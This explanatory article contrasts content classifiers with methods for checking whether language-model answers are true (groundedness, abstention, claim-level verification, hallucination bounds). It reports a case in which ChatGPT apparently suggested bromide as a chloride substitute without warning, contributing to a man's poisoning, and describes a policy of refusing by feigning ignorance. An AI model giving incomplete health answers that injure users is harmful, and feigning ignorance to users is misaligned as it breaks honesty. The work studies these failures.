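# Checking whether language model answers are true: content classification, source binding, citation and abstention

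## Whether an answer is allowed and whether it is true

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People ask such programs about medicines, court cases and the news. An answer may break the provider's rules, as instructions for making a weapon would, or it may be false. Providers use content classifiers to guard against rule-breaking. These are models or rules that label a prompt or an answer as permitted or prohibited under a written policy. Developers and researchers guard against falsehood by comparing an answer with evidence, tying its figures to identified sources, requiring citations, or withholding the answer when it is likely to be wrong. People tend to discuss both problems as "safety" because either can injure someone, but a tool built for one gives little assurance about the other.

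This example uses an invented children's medicine, and its figures should not be used to dose a real one. The label gives a dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight and a daily limit of 60 mg per kilogram. The medicine is a suspension (a liquid with the drug dispersed in it) containing 120 mg in every 5 ml, or 120 ÷ 5 = 24 mg per millilitre. A child who weighs 12 kg gets 12 × 15 = 180 mg per dose, which is 180 ÷ 24 = 7.5 ml. The daily limit for this child is 12 × 60 = 720 mg, which is four doses, or 30 ml.

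Suppose a chatbot replies that one dose for a 12 kg child is 1,800 mg, and adds that the parent should shake the bottle well and ask a pharmacist if anything is unclear. That is ten times the right dose and two and a half times the limit for a whole day. It comes to 75 ml, or fifteen 5 ml spoonfuls instead of one and a half. A parent might notice while measuring it out that this is too much, but nothing in the wording shows the error, since the same sentence would be correct with 180 in place of 1,800.

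### Four combinations

Whether an answer is permitted does not determine whether it is true, or vice versa. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains examples of different combinations of the two properties.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | "One dose is 180 mg", for the 12 kg child | "One dose is 1,800 mg", for the same child |
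| **Prohibited** | The correct volume of a sphere, for a user who says it is for a bomb | An incorrect volume, for the same user |

Whether a model may give a true answer can depend on the user's stated purpose. In one example, a user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of 1 metre and asks for its volume, to be sure of buying enough explosive. School geometry gives the answer, ⁴⁄₃π or about 4.2 cubic metres, but OpenAI wants the model to refuse. In a second example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of the same radius but shows no sign of intending to build one, and the model should calculate the volume and add a short safety note. If the model told the would-be builder 4π, the answer would be wrong by a factor of three and would still break the rule against helping.

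Privacy rules are a plainer case of a policy blocking true statements. OpenAI allows the model to give out the office telephone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. Disclosing the mobile number does more harm if it is right than if it is wrong, so the objection is hardly about accuracy.

The wrong dose is a permitted falsehood. So is another of OpenAI's examples, the statement that the capital of Australia is Sydney, since no policy forbids naming capitals. A user may even want a permitted falsehood. If someone writing satire asks for invented government statistics, the model should supply them, because that user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Factual accuracy therefore depends on whether what an answer asserts, meaning what it presents to somebody as true, is true of the world or of the particular case.

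A provider could widen the prohibition, for example by forbidding any answer that states a dose for a child. This policy would block both the 1,800 mg sentence and the 180 mg one, moving them from the top row of the grid to the bottom without distinguishing between them. That may be the right choice for some products, but it would also block every correct child dose the system would have given.

OpenAI makes much the same distinction when it classifies risks. It separates misaligned goals, where the model pursues the wrong objective, from execution errors, where it understands the task but makes a mistake, and from harmful instructions, where doing what the user asked causes harm. OpenAI gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error. Its rules follow this division. The chapter "Stay in bounds" covers content the model should withhold, while the instruction to get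 facts right is in another chapter, "Do the best work". In February 2025, OpenAI described the bounds chapter as covering all its intended reasons for refusal. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) still listed bounds separately from honesty and factuality.

The two sets of rules also differ in who can override them. No user, developer or system message can lift the ban on detailed weapons instructions. The rule against factual errors ranks lower, and users can override it, which allows for requests like the satirist's.

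The chapters are not completely separate. "Stay in bounds" includes a rule that, on medical, legal and financial questions, the model should inform the user, leave definitive advice to a licensed professional, and attach a brief disclaimer. That rule governs how an answer presents itself. An answer with the tenfold dose could meet it by presenting the dose as general information and recommending a doctor, yet still fail the separate requirement that factual claims be correct. All of this is one company's statement of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match it. The statement is good evidence of how a developer divides the problem, but it doesn't show how often the models get a dose right.

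### False, ungrounded, or both

A language model's false statements are usually called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as plausible but false statements. In its example, the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong.

The explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. Nothing in that text marks each statement as true or false, so the model learns to approximate fluent language from examples. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, and errors in them disappear as models grow. Arbitrary facts that appear rarely, such as the birthday of somebody's pet, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. A dose on a label probably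 falls between the two, since pharmacology makes many figures absurd, but the sentence is equally grammatical with 180 or 1,800.

Other researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, adopt an earlier distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which involve the model's context or instructions. In this broader sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the source given to the model.

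The second half of that definition concerns groundedness, which is whether the documents given to the model support its answer. An answer can be grounded but false, or true but ungrounded. Suppose a clinic's system gives the model a copy of the label that misprints 15 mg per kilogram as 150. The model multiplies correctly and answers 1,800 mg, which is fully grounded but ten times too high. If the system instead fetches the leaflet for a different medicine, the model might still answer 180 mg from what it learned in training. That answer is true, but nothing in the leaflet supports it. A checker that had only the leaflet could correctly call the answer unsupported, but could not conclude from that alone that it was false.

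An answer can also be wrong in a way that no document about the medicine can reveal. If the child in fact weighs 9 kg, the dose according to the label is 135 mg, and 180 mg is a third too much. The label and the multiplication are correct, but the answer is false for this child. Dosing depends on facts about both the patient and the drug, which come from different records.

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so much of the work on factual error breaks answers into claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own. For example, a reply might say that the dose of a drug is 15 mg per kilogram, that the suspension contains 120 mg in 5 ml, that a 12 kg child therefore needs 1,800 mg, and that 1,800 mg is 75 ml of the suspension. Three of the four claims are true, including the last, which correctly converts a wrong number. Scoring the reply by its share of true claims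 would give it 75%, even though the false claim would lead to a harmful tenfold overdose.

### Declining to answer, on two different grounds

A system can also decline to answer, either by abstaining or by refusing. It abstains when the answer is likely to be wrong or nobody can establish it from what is available. It refuses when a policy prohibits the content, regardless of what the model could have produced. If a parent asks for the dose without giving the child's weight, the system should abstain, ideally by asking for the weight. If someone announces a plan to poison a relative and asks how much it would take, the system should refuse. The system can answer the parent once it has the weight, but no amount of extra pharmacological data would make it acceptable to answer the question about poisoning.

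Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built a set of questions around this contrast. They distinguish knowledge-based refusal, which has epistemic grounds, from safety-based refusal, which has normative grounds. One of their templates asks how to find the telephone number of some target. If the target is fictional or does not exist, the model should decline for lack of knowledge. If the target is real but sensitive, the model should decline on grounds of privacy, though the two refusals can read almost alike. They also made a control for each question, with a minimal edit that removes the reason for declining, so the same template yields two questions to answer and two to decline.

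The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does not separate the terms in this way. It defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query and gives three possible grounds for it. For a question x and a candidate answer y, a(x) is how answerable the question is, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the answer, and h(x, y) is how well the question and answer agree with human values such as safety and privacy. Each runs from 0 to 1. If any of the three is 0, the refusal function r(x, y) equals 1 and the system withholds the answer entirely.

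This definition is sensible for designing a chatbot, since all three grounds lead to the same action. It is less useful for studying errors, because r = 1 does not show which ground applied. A high rate of declined questions could mean a cautious system or merely a strict policy. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a narrower sense, in which a model abstains when it gives no definitive answer to a query that it cannot reliably resolve. This sense roughly covers the survey's first two grounds and omits the third, and it is the one that matters for factual error.

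A good abstention often explains why the model can't answer and asks for what it needs. In an example from OpenAI, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should explain that the label is illegible and ask for the pill's name. The model commits a violation if it guesses that the pill looks like ibuprofen, or if it replies only that it cannot answer.

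A reply's wording does not reliably show whether the model is refusing or abstaining, and sometimes this is deliberate. When even a refusal would disclose something dangerous, OpenAI instructs the model to answer as if it did not have the information. In OpenAI's example, a user tries to confirm that certain chemicals combine into a weapon, and the model refuses in the form of an abstention by saying it is not aware of any such application. OpenAI expects such prompts to be extremely rare in normal use.

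Two rankings in the same OpenAI document show that an answer can be true and still not be allowed. For questions of fact, the order from best to worst is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. For confidential information, the order is a good answer, a refusal, a lie by omission, an outright lie and, last, revealing the information, even though what is revealed is true.

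### What each method takes in and gives back

Four families of method act on these distinctions, and they differ in what they need as input.

- A content classifier takes in a prompt or an answer and returns a label under a policy, as with Meta's Llama Guard, which, in the description given by *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), sorts text into predefined safety categories such as self-harm or hate speech.
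- A verifier takes in a claim together with some evidence and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted, or not enough evidence.
- Source binding with citation takes in a question and a set of identified documents or records, and returns an answer in which each critical value stays linked to the passage it came from.
- An abstention method takes in a question, a candidate answer, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right and a threshold, and returns either the answer or, in the version that Terven and colleagues test, the bare statement that it does not know.

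Each method would need something different to stop the 1,800 mg sentence. The classifier would need a category for wrong numbers, which a policy about prohibited subjects does not provide. A verifier would need the label and the child's weight, and would have to do the multiplication. Source binding can guarantee that the 15 came from the label and the 12 from the child's record, but someone or something must still multiply them correctly. The abstention method needs the estimated probability to fall below the threshold when the answer is wrong, but a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

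## How content classifiers work and why a wrong dose passes them

A content classifier starts with a written policy that divides prohibited content into categories. Annotators label example texts under that policy, developers train a model on the labels, and the model scores new texts. The operator sets a threshold and decides what happens to any text that scores above it. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes each of these steps for a family of openly released classifiers from IBM Research.

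### From a written policy to a decision

The guide for Granite Guardian's annotators has eight categories. Six make a text unsafe: bias, jailbreaking (manipulating an AI system into producing prohibited content), violence, profanity, sexual content and unethical behaviour. The seventh is for replies in which an AI system declines a task. The eighth, "other", covers everything else, and the guide's example is a question about the weather in New York. Annotators could also mark a text unsafe if they judged by common sense that an AI model should not produce it.

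For the first batch of examples, the researchers took opening messages from a collection that Anthropic had made for harmlessness research and generated replies with three language models, which gave them 7,000 pairs of message and reply. Three people labelled each pair independently. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on replies was 0.86 for violence but only 0.67 for jailbreaking. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025), the shorter conference version, describes two rules for settling disagreements. Under the strict rule, a text is unsafe if at least two of the three annotators call it unsafe. Under the relaxed rule, one is enough.

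The team then ran an early version of the classifier on unlabelled texts and sent annotators 1,000 cases in which it had scored "safe" and "unsafe" almost equally. They also generated artificial examples, including harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. These requests should teach the classifier not to block a text for its vocabulary alone.

Granite Guardian is itself a language model. For each text, the software fills in a template with an instruction to act as a safety agent, the message or reply to be judged, a definition of one risk, and a request for a "Yes" or "No". The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The software looks at the 20 most likely, adds up the probabilities of the variants of "yes" to get y, and does the same with "no" to get n. The score is then

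probability of risk = y / (y + n).

If y is 0.63 and n is 0.27, the score is 0.63 ÷ 0.90 = 0.70. A threshold of 0.5, which Padhi and colleagues used in their tests, would flag this text, but a threshold of 0.8 would not. The classifier returns only the label and the score. The operator's software then blocks the message, replaces the reply or passes the case to a human reviewer.

Meta's Llama Guard classifier reads a template that lists all its categories and generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. In *WildGuard*, Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained one model to detect harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. A refusal label records only that a model declined to answer, not why.

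### Missed texts and false alarms

Classifiers make mistakes even on the content they are built to catch. Padhi and colleagues tested several classifiers on a pool of eight public datasets of harmful and harmless texts.

| Classifier | Harmful texts it caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 8B | 73.5% | 78.1% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 74.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60.7% | 85.7% |
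| ShieldGemma 27B | 29.5% | 84.9% |

These figures come from IBM's comparison of its own product with rivals, and they cover models from 2024, so newer classifiers may do better. ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, had a low catch rate partly because the researchers gave it only a policy on dangerous content, while the datasets also contained other kinds of harm.

An operator can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold. When Padhi and colleagues allowed the larger Granite model to flag about 10% of harmless texts, it caught 68% of the harmful ones. The share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common harmful texts are. If 100 of a service's 10,000 messages were harmful, a classifier with those rates would catch 68 of them and also flag 990 harmless messages, so about 94% of its flags would be false alarms. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify, because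 some of the test datasets include harmless texts chosen to look harmful. Still, how common harmful texts are may explain part of the difference between the model's results on two of the datasets. F1 combines the two percentages in the table into one score, with 1 as the best. The larger Granite model scored 0.874 on a dataset where 65% of the texts were harmful, and 0.649 on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries of which about 13% were harmful.

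False alarms matter a great deal in medicine because a worried parent and somebody thinking of an overdose might use the same words to ask about the largest safe dose of a painkiller. The figures show that these classifiers routinely block harmless text, but none of the eight datasets is a collection of medical questions, so the figures do not measure how often harmless questions about doses are blocked. The policies themselves can also be broad. Padhi and colleagues give "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of a harmful prompt, though a person locked out of their own phone might well ask it.

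Han and colleagues warn that WildGuard, too, will sometimes let harmful requests or unsafe replies through. All of these errors are about whether a text is prohibited, so a classifier that made none of them could still pass a wrong dose.

### The wrong dose under each category

Suppose a parent asks about the invented children's medicine, and one chatbot correctly answers, "The dose is 15 mg per kilogram", while another says 150. Neither sentence expresses prejudice, manipulates an AI system, promotes or describes violence, or contains profanity or sexual content. The unethical behaviour category covers actions that break moral or legal standards, and neither sentence describes one. Both sentences, like text about the weather in New York, therefore belong in "other" under Granite Guardian's guide.

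The result is the same under the eight categories of OpenAI's published moderation dataset, which Padhi and colleagues also used: sexual content, hate, violence, harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. Self-harm comes closest, but a parent measuring medicine for a sick child is not harming themselves. In a conversation about a deliberate overdose, the category would apply equally to the correct and the wrong figure.

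The common-sense clause in IBM's guide gives annotators more discretion, so one who recognised 150 mg per kilogram as a tenfold overdose could fairly mark the sentence unsafe. But the annotators saw only a message and a reply, not the medicine's label, so they would have had to know the dose already. Although a few pharmacists might know it for a common drug, most people would have no reason to mark the two sentences differently, and a model trained on their judgements would not learn to distinguish them.

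Some policies mention falsehood. Padhi and colleagues used misinformation as one of four broad groups when they generated artificial harmful prompts. But those prompts are requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for a false story to spread. The parent has asked for the true dose, so nothing in the request suggests that the reply will be wrong.

Granite Guardian accepts new risk definitions without retraining, so an operator could add "the reply states an incorrect dose of a medicine" to the template and get a score. But the definition does not contain the correct dose. The score would depend on what the model had learned about that medicine in training, which might be accurate, out of date or nothing.

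Some errors would also remain under any policy, because a classifier's output depends only on the text and the policy, while the truth of the text can depend on other facts. Suppose a chatbot tells two parents "One dose is 180 mg", and neither has mentioned their child's weight. The sentence is true for the first child, who weighs 12 kg, but false for the second, who weighs 9 kg. Since the text and the policy are the same in both cases, the classifier must either pass both sentences or block both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

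This puts a calculable limit on accuracy. If the sentence is true for 90% of the children whose parents receive it, a classifier does best by passing it every time, which makes it wrong 10% of the time. In general, if the sentence is true in a share q of cases that look the same, the error rate cannot fall below the smaller of q and 1 − q. A larger model or more training examples would not help, because the classifier would still lack the child's weight.

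A classifier that had learned the right dose could tell apart two sentences with doses of 15 and 150 mg per kilogram, because the numbers differ. Current classifiers pass the wrong dose because their policies and labels don't cover dosing, which a developer could in principle change.

### Bromide in place of salt

A poisoning case that US doctors published in August 2025 shows how an answer can do harm without falling under any of these categories. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

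The man had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range (7.3 mg per litre). Too much bromide causes bromism, a syndrome whose symptoms include paranoia and hallucinations. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

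The doctors never had access to the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not establish what it had told him. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He reported reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors thought the answer had probably been about some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

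If the man received a similar answer, it was a permitted one, because a statement that bromide can replace chloride is not violent, sexual, hateful or an incitement to crime. The statement is also hard to call simply false, because its truth depends on what the chloride is for. The substitution may be reasonable in a cleaning product but is dangerous in a healthy person's dinner. Doctors once even recommended it in food, as a treatment for epilepsy. The medical note *Bromide of Sodium* (1871) reports the view of Meredith Clymer, a New York physician, that epileptic patients could take sodium bromide with their meals in place of common salt, which it resembles in taste. He usually gave 20 grains three times a day, or nearly 4 grams in all.

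The answer lacked the man's purpose, much as "One dose is 180 mg" lacks the child's weight. A classifier checking the exchange would also have lacked this information unless he had mentioned it, but the chatbot could have asked him.

Later versions seem to do so. In Ars Technica's *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, a journalist put the question to a newer free version of ChatGPT. It first asked whether the goal was to eat less salt, avoid toxic chlorine compounds or replace cleaning agents, but its answer still included bromide. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) tried the man's question and five common health questions on four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, but he thought the answers left important things out. These informal trials covered only a few questions, so they cannot show how often such errors still happen.

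Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson first responded by referring the reporter to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that OpenAI said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Such a prompt might have helped this man, but it would not have corrected the chemistry in ChatGPT's answer.

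### Training a classifier on truth

The most serious objection to this argument is that developers don't have to train classifiers only on prohibited content. They could collect thousands of true and false statements about medicines, label them, and train a model to tell them apart. The model could learn that 15 mg per kilogram is right for this medicine. Even for a drug that rarely appeared in its training data, it might learn that 150 mg per kilogram is implausible for medicines of that type.

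A filter of this kind could work for facts that appear often and seldom change, and it would probably catch some dangerous answers. But it would be limited by its training data. If the manufacturer changed the suspension from 120 mg in 5 ml to 240 mg in 5 ml, the classifier would still approve the old volume, which would now contain twice the dose. It would also have little basis for judging doses of a drug that its training data hardly mentioned, and it could not account for the child's weight unless someone supplied it.

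In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues formalize the connection between judging whether text is true and producing true text. They imagine a test called "is it valid", in which half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the training data and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. The task is to tell them apart. They show that any language model can be turned into a classifier for this test, and that if the classifier does badly, the language model must produce errors.

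Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. The classifier calls a text valid if the language model would generate it with a probability greater than 1/|E|. Write err for the probability that the language model generates an error and err_iiv for the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

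The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the training data and the share of the model's output that fall above the 1/|E| threshold. If both corrections are small and the classifier misclassifies 10% of the test examples, the model must produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

The factor of two comes from considering the classifier's two kinds of mistake.

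- **It accepts an error.** Errors make up half the test and all are equally likely, so any one of them accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. But the classifier accepts an error only if the language model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than double.
- **It rejects a valid text.** Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up a share b of the training data. They are then b/2 of the test. A calibrated model also produces text from below the line about b of the time. Valid texts can account for only |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of b must be errors, and apart from the corrections that is again twice b/2.

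This result both supports and weakens the objection. Producing valid text is harder than recognising it, so a classifier trained to recognise true statements could be more accurate than the chatbot it checks. But both fail when the facts cannot be learned from the training data.

### A floor set by facts that appear once

Birthdays are the standard example of such facts, since a date either appeared in the training data or did not. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing using an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in it. A calibrated model answers birthday questions about as often as they are answered in the training data, and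 for these people it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The exact bound is slightly lower. With sr for the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once), |E_c| for the number of possible wrong answers to question c, and N for the number of training examples, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%,

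err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the first correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the second correction is also about half a point. If the model is perfectly calibrated, a singleton rate of 20% then gives a floor of about 19%. With a million examples, the second correction grows to almost 12 points and the floor drops below 8%. With 10,000, it exceeds 90 points and the bound gives no information, so the result is mainly useful for very large training sets.

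The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* formalizes the argument from missing information. Its key step is that a model's output cannot depend on a fact that was absent from its training, so a person's birthday can be treated as if it were picked at random after training ended. On the "is it valid" test, a classifier is right about such a date only half the time on average. A particular child's weight is also absent from training, however good the model's pharmacology is.

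Kalai and colleagues prove all this under assumptions that real systems only partly meet. They assume that the training data contain no errors, that later questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and that each question has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random, with only one way to write it. Errors in real training data would probably raise the rate of false answers. The assumption of random answers fits doses poorly because pharmacology rules out many wrong figures, so the floor on false answers about doses should be lower than the singleton rate suggests.

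The most important assumption is calibration. It is reasonable for pretraining, which rewards a model for matching the training data, but later training can break it. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never state a falsehood, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated. The floor therefore shows where false answers come from when a model has only its training to draw on and answers anyway, but not that a finished chatbot must invent facts at any particular rate. Models also make errors that have nothing to do with rarity, such as miscounting the letters in common words, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way models break text into pieces larger than a letter.

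A developer can also supply the missing facts when the model answers. Besides its harm categories, Granite Guardian has a groundedness check, whose template takes a reference document as well as the reply. In one of Padhi and colleagues' examples, the document says that an Andy Warhol film was first shown on July 16, 1964, by Jonas Mekas, who was born on December 24, 1922. The reply gives Mekas's date of birth as the date of the showing. Nothing in the reply is offensive, so the harm categories do not apply, but a model with the document can find the mistake by comparing the dates. Similarly, a model with the children's medicine label could find that 150 contradicts 15.

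## Checking an answer claim by claim against evidence

Claim-level verification compares each claim in an answer with evidence. Suppose a parent asks about a children's medicine and a chatbot replies, "The suspension contains 120 mg in 5 ml. Give 150 mg/kg per dose, and no more than 60 mg/kg in a day." Software can check this reply against the medicine's label in five steps.

1. A language model splits the reply into claims. There are three here: the strength of the suspension, the single dose and the daily limit.
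2. The model rewrites each claim so that it is readable on its own. "Give 150 mg/kg per dose" names no medicine, so it becomes "One dose of this medicine is 150 mg per kilogram of body weight", with the medicine's name filled in.
3. A search component fetches evidence for each claim. For the dose, that is the line of the label that gives 15 mg per kilogram.
4. A verifier judges entailment, which is whether the claim must be true if the evidence is. It returns supported, contradicted or not enough evidence.
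5. The software combines the verdicts into a score, or into a decision about whether to release the answer.

The strength and the daily limit match the label, so the verifier should mark both as supported. It should mark the dose as contradicted, because one dose for the same child cannot be both 15 and 150 mg per kilogram. A verifier that received only the line about the daily limit could still reject the dose, since 150 mg per kilogram is more than the 60 a child may have in a whole day. It should mark the dose as "not enough evidence" if it received only the line about the strength, and as "supported" if it received the clinic's misprinted label.

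Entailment is different from similarity. One simple measure of similarity divides the number of distinct words two sentences share by the total number of distinct words in both. "The dose is 15 mg per kilogram" and "The dose is 150 mg per kilogram" share six words out of eight, so they score 0.75. "Give 15 milligrams for every kilo of body weight" means the same as the first sentence but shares only the number, one word out of 15, so it scores 0.07. This measure would rank the wrong dose far above the correct paraphrase. Developers therefore train verifiers on examples of supported and unsupported claims, or instruct a general language model to judge support.

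### Splitting the answer and finding the evidence

Language models now split answers into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its source answer, and 13 others made sense only with the surrounding text. Splitting was somewhat less reliable in *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, where 11 of 120 segments had problems, including five whose meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the scores very little.

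Splitting a claim into smaller ones helps only if each smaller claim is paired with its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller ones. Annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each small claim. A model judged the original claims significantly better when each small claim came with its own sentences. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every small claim, splitting did not improve the results and often made them worse.

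The best results also depended on giving the model correct verdicts for the small claims, which a real system would have to work out for itself. When those verdicts contained errors, a verifier that left doubtful claims undecided did less damage than one that guessed. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) adds that accuracy falls as the input gets longer and depends on where the relevant evidence appears in it. A verifier checking claims about a medicine would therefore probably do better with only the dosing line when checking the dose, and only the strength line when checking the strength, than with the whole leaflet.

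### What the share of supported claims measures

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to count them. *FActScore* (2023) defined the score of an answer y as

f(y) = (1/|A_y|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C],

where A_y is the set of claims in the answer, |A_y| is how many there are, and C is the source of evidence. The sum runs over every claim a in the set, adding 1 if C supports it and 0 if not. The reply to the parent has two supported claims out of three, so f(y) is 67%. A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answers.

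*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this formula: there is no dispute about whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Equal weighting works poorly in medicine, and *VetScore* weights claims by risk instead. If, for illustration, the dose counted ten times as much as each of the other claims, the reply would score 2/12, or 17%. But any average can hide one serious error in a long enough answer, so a system whose answers include doses should require support for every critical claim.

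A high share of correct claims can also go with a surprisingly low share of correct answers. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If each claim had a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, about 18% of 10-claim answers and 33% of 20-claim answers would contain at least one error. For 98% of 10-claim answers to be fully correct, each claim would need to be correct about 99.8% of the time.

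Errors in real answers are rarely independent. For example, a wrong dose in milligrams usually leads to a wrong volume in millilitres. When errors occur together, more answers contain none, so the share of error-free answers may be higher than 82%. It cannot exceed 98%, and it cannot fall below 80% because ten risks of 2% add up to at most 20%.

### From biographies to benchmarks

FActScore measured the precision of biographies written by models, which is the share of their claims that are right. It did not measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that a biography includes, so a model could improve its score by writing less.

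SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 to judge long answers against Google search results. Its score, F1@K, accounted for length through K, the number of supported facts a reader would want. If an answer has S supported facts and N unsupported ones, precision is P = S/(S + N), recall is R = min(S/K, 1), and the score is 2PR/(P + R). Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64, which implies a recall of about 61%, or roughly 39 supported facts per answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 but 66.4 with K at 178.

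The choice of source also affects the verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) used the same procedure with Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82, probably because one source may support a claim that another doesn't.

Researchers also built smaller models that only check claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a model with 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on realistic errors generated by GPT-4, and the model matched GPT-4's accuracy. The paper also combined existing datasets into a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. The benchmark measures groundedness rather than truth, because it tests whether a document logically supports a statement (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*).

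Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that, as of November 2026, their own product had a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, almost the same as the best earlier system. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing would score about 50%. The top five published systems were within about a point of each other, and the margin of error on the product's own score was two points wide, so the order of the five means little.

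GauntletScore combines the verdicts of three commercial models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson also tested each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Model A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Model B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
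| Model C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The differences in balanced accuracy are small, but the verifiers make different mistakes. Model A missed about a third of the unsupported claims and model C about a fifth. For doses, a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, so model C might be the better choice despite scoring below GauntletScore. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They have not released its code, but they published its verdict on every claim, so others can check the total.

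Other benchmarks test the model that writes the answer. Google DeepMind (2024) built FACTS Grounding from 1,719 examples, each with a document and an instruction to rely only on that document. The company kept 859 of the examples private so that developers could not train on them. Judge models first decide whether an answer addresses the request and then whether the document fully supports it, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Without the first step, a model could do well by giving short, evasive answers.

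Models still make unsupported claims when they are given the source document. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard of hallucination rates in summaries, run by Vectara, a company that sells a verifier. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. But Vectara measures these rates with its own verifier, so some of the differences may reflect the verifier's errors.

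### Groundedness checks in commercial products

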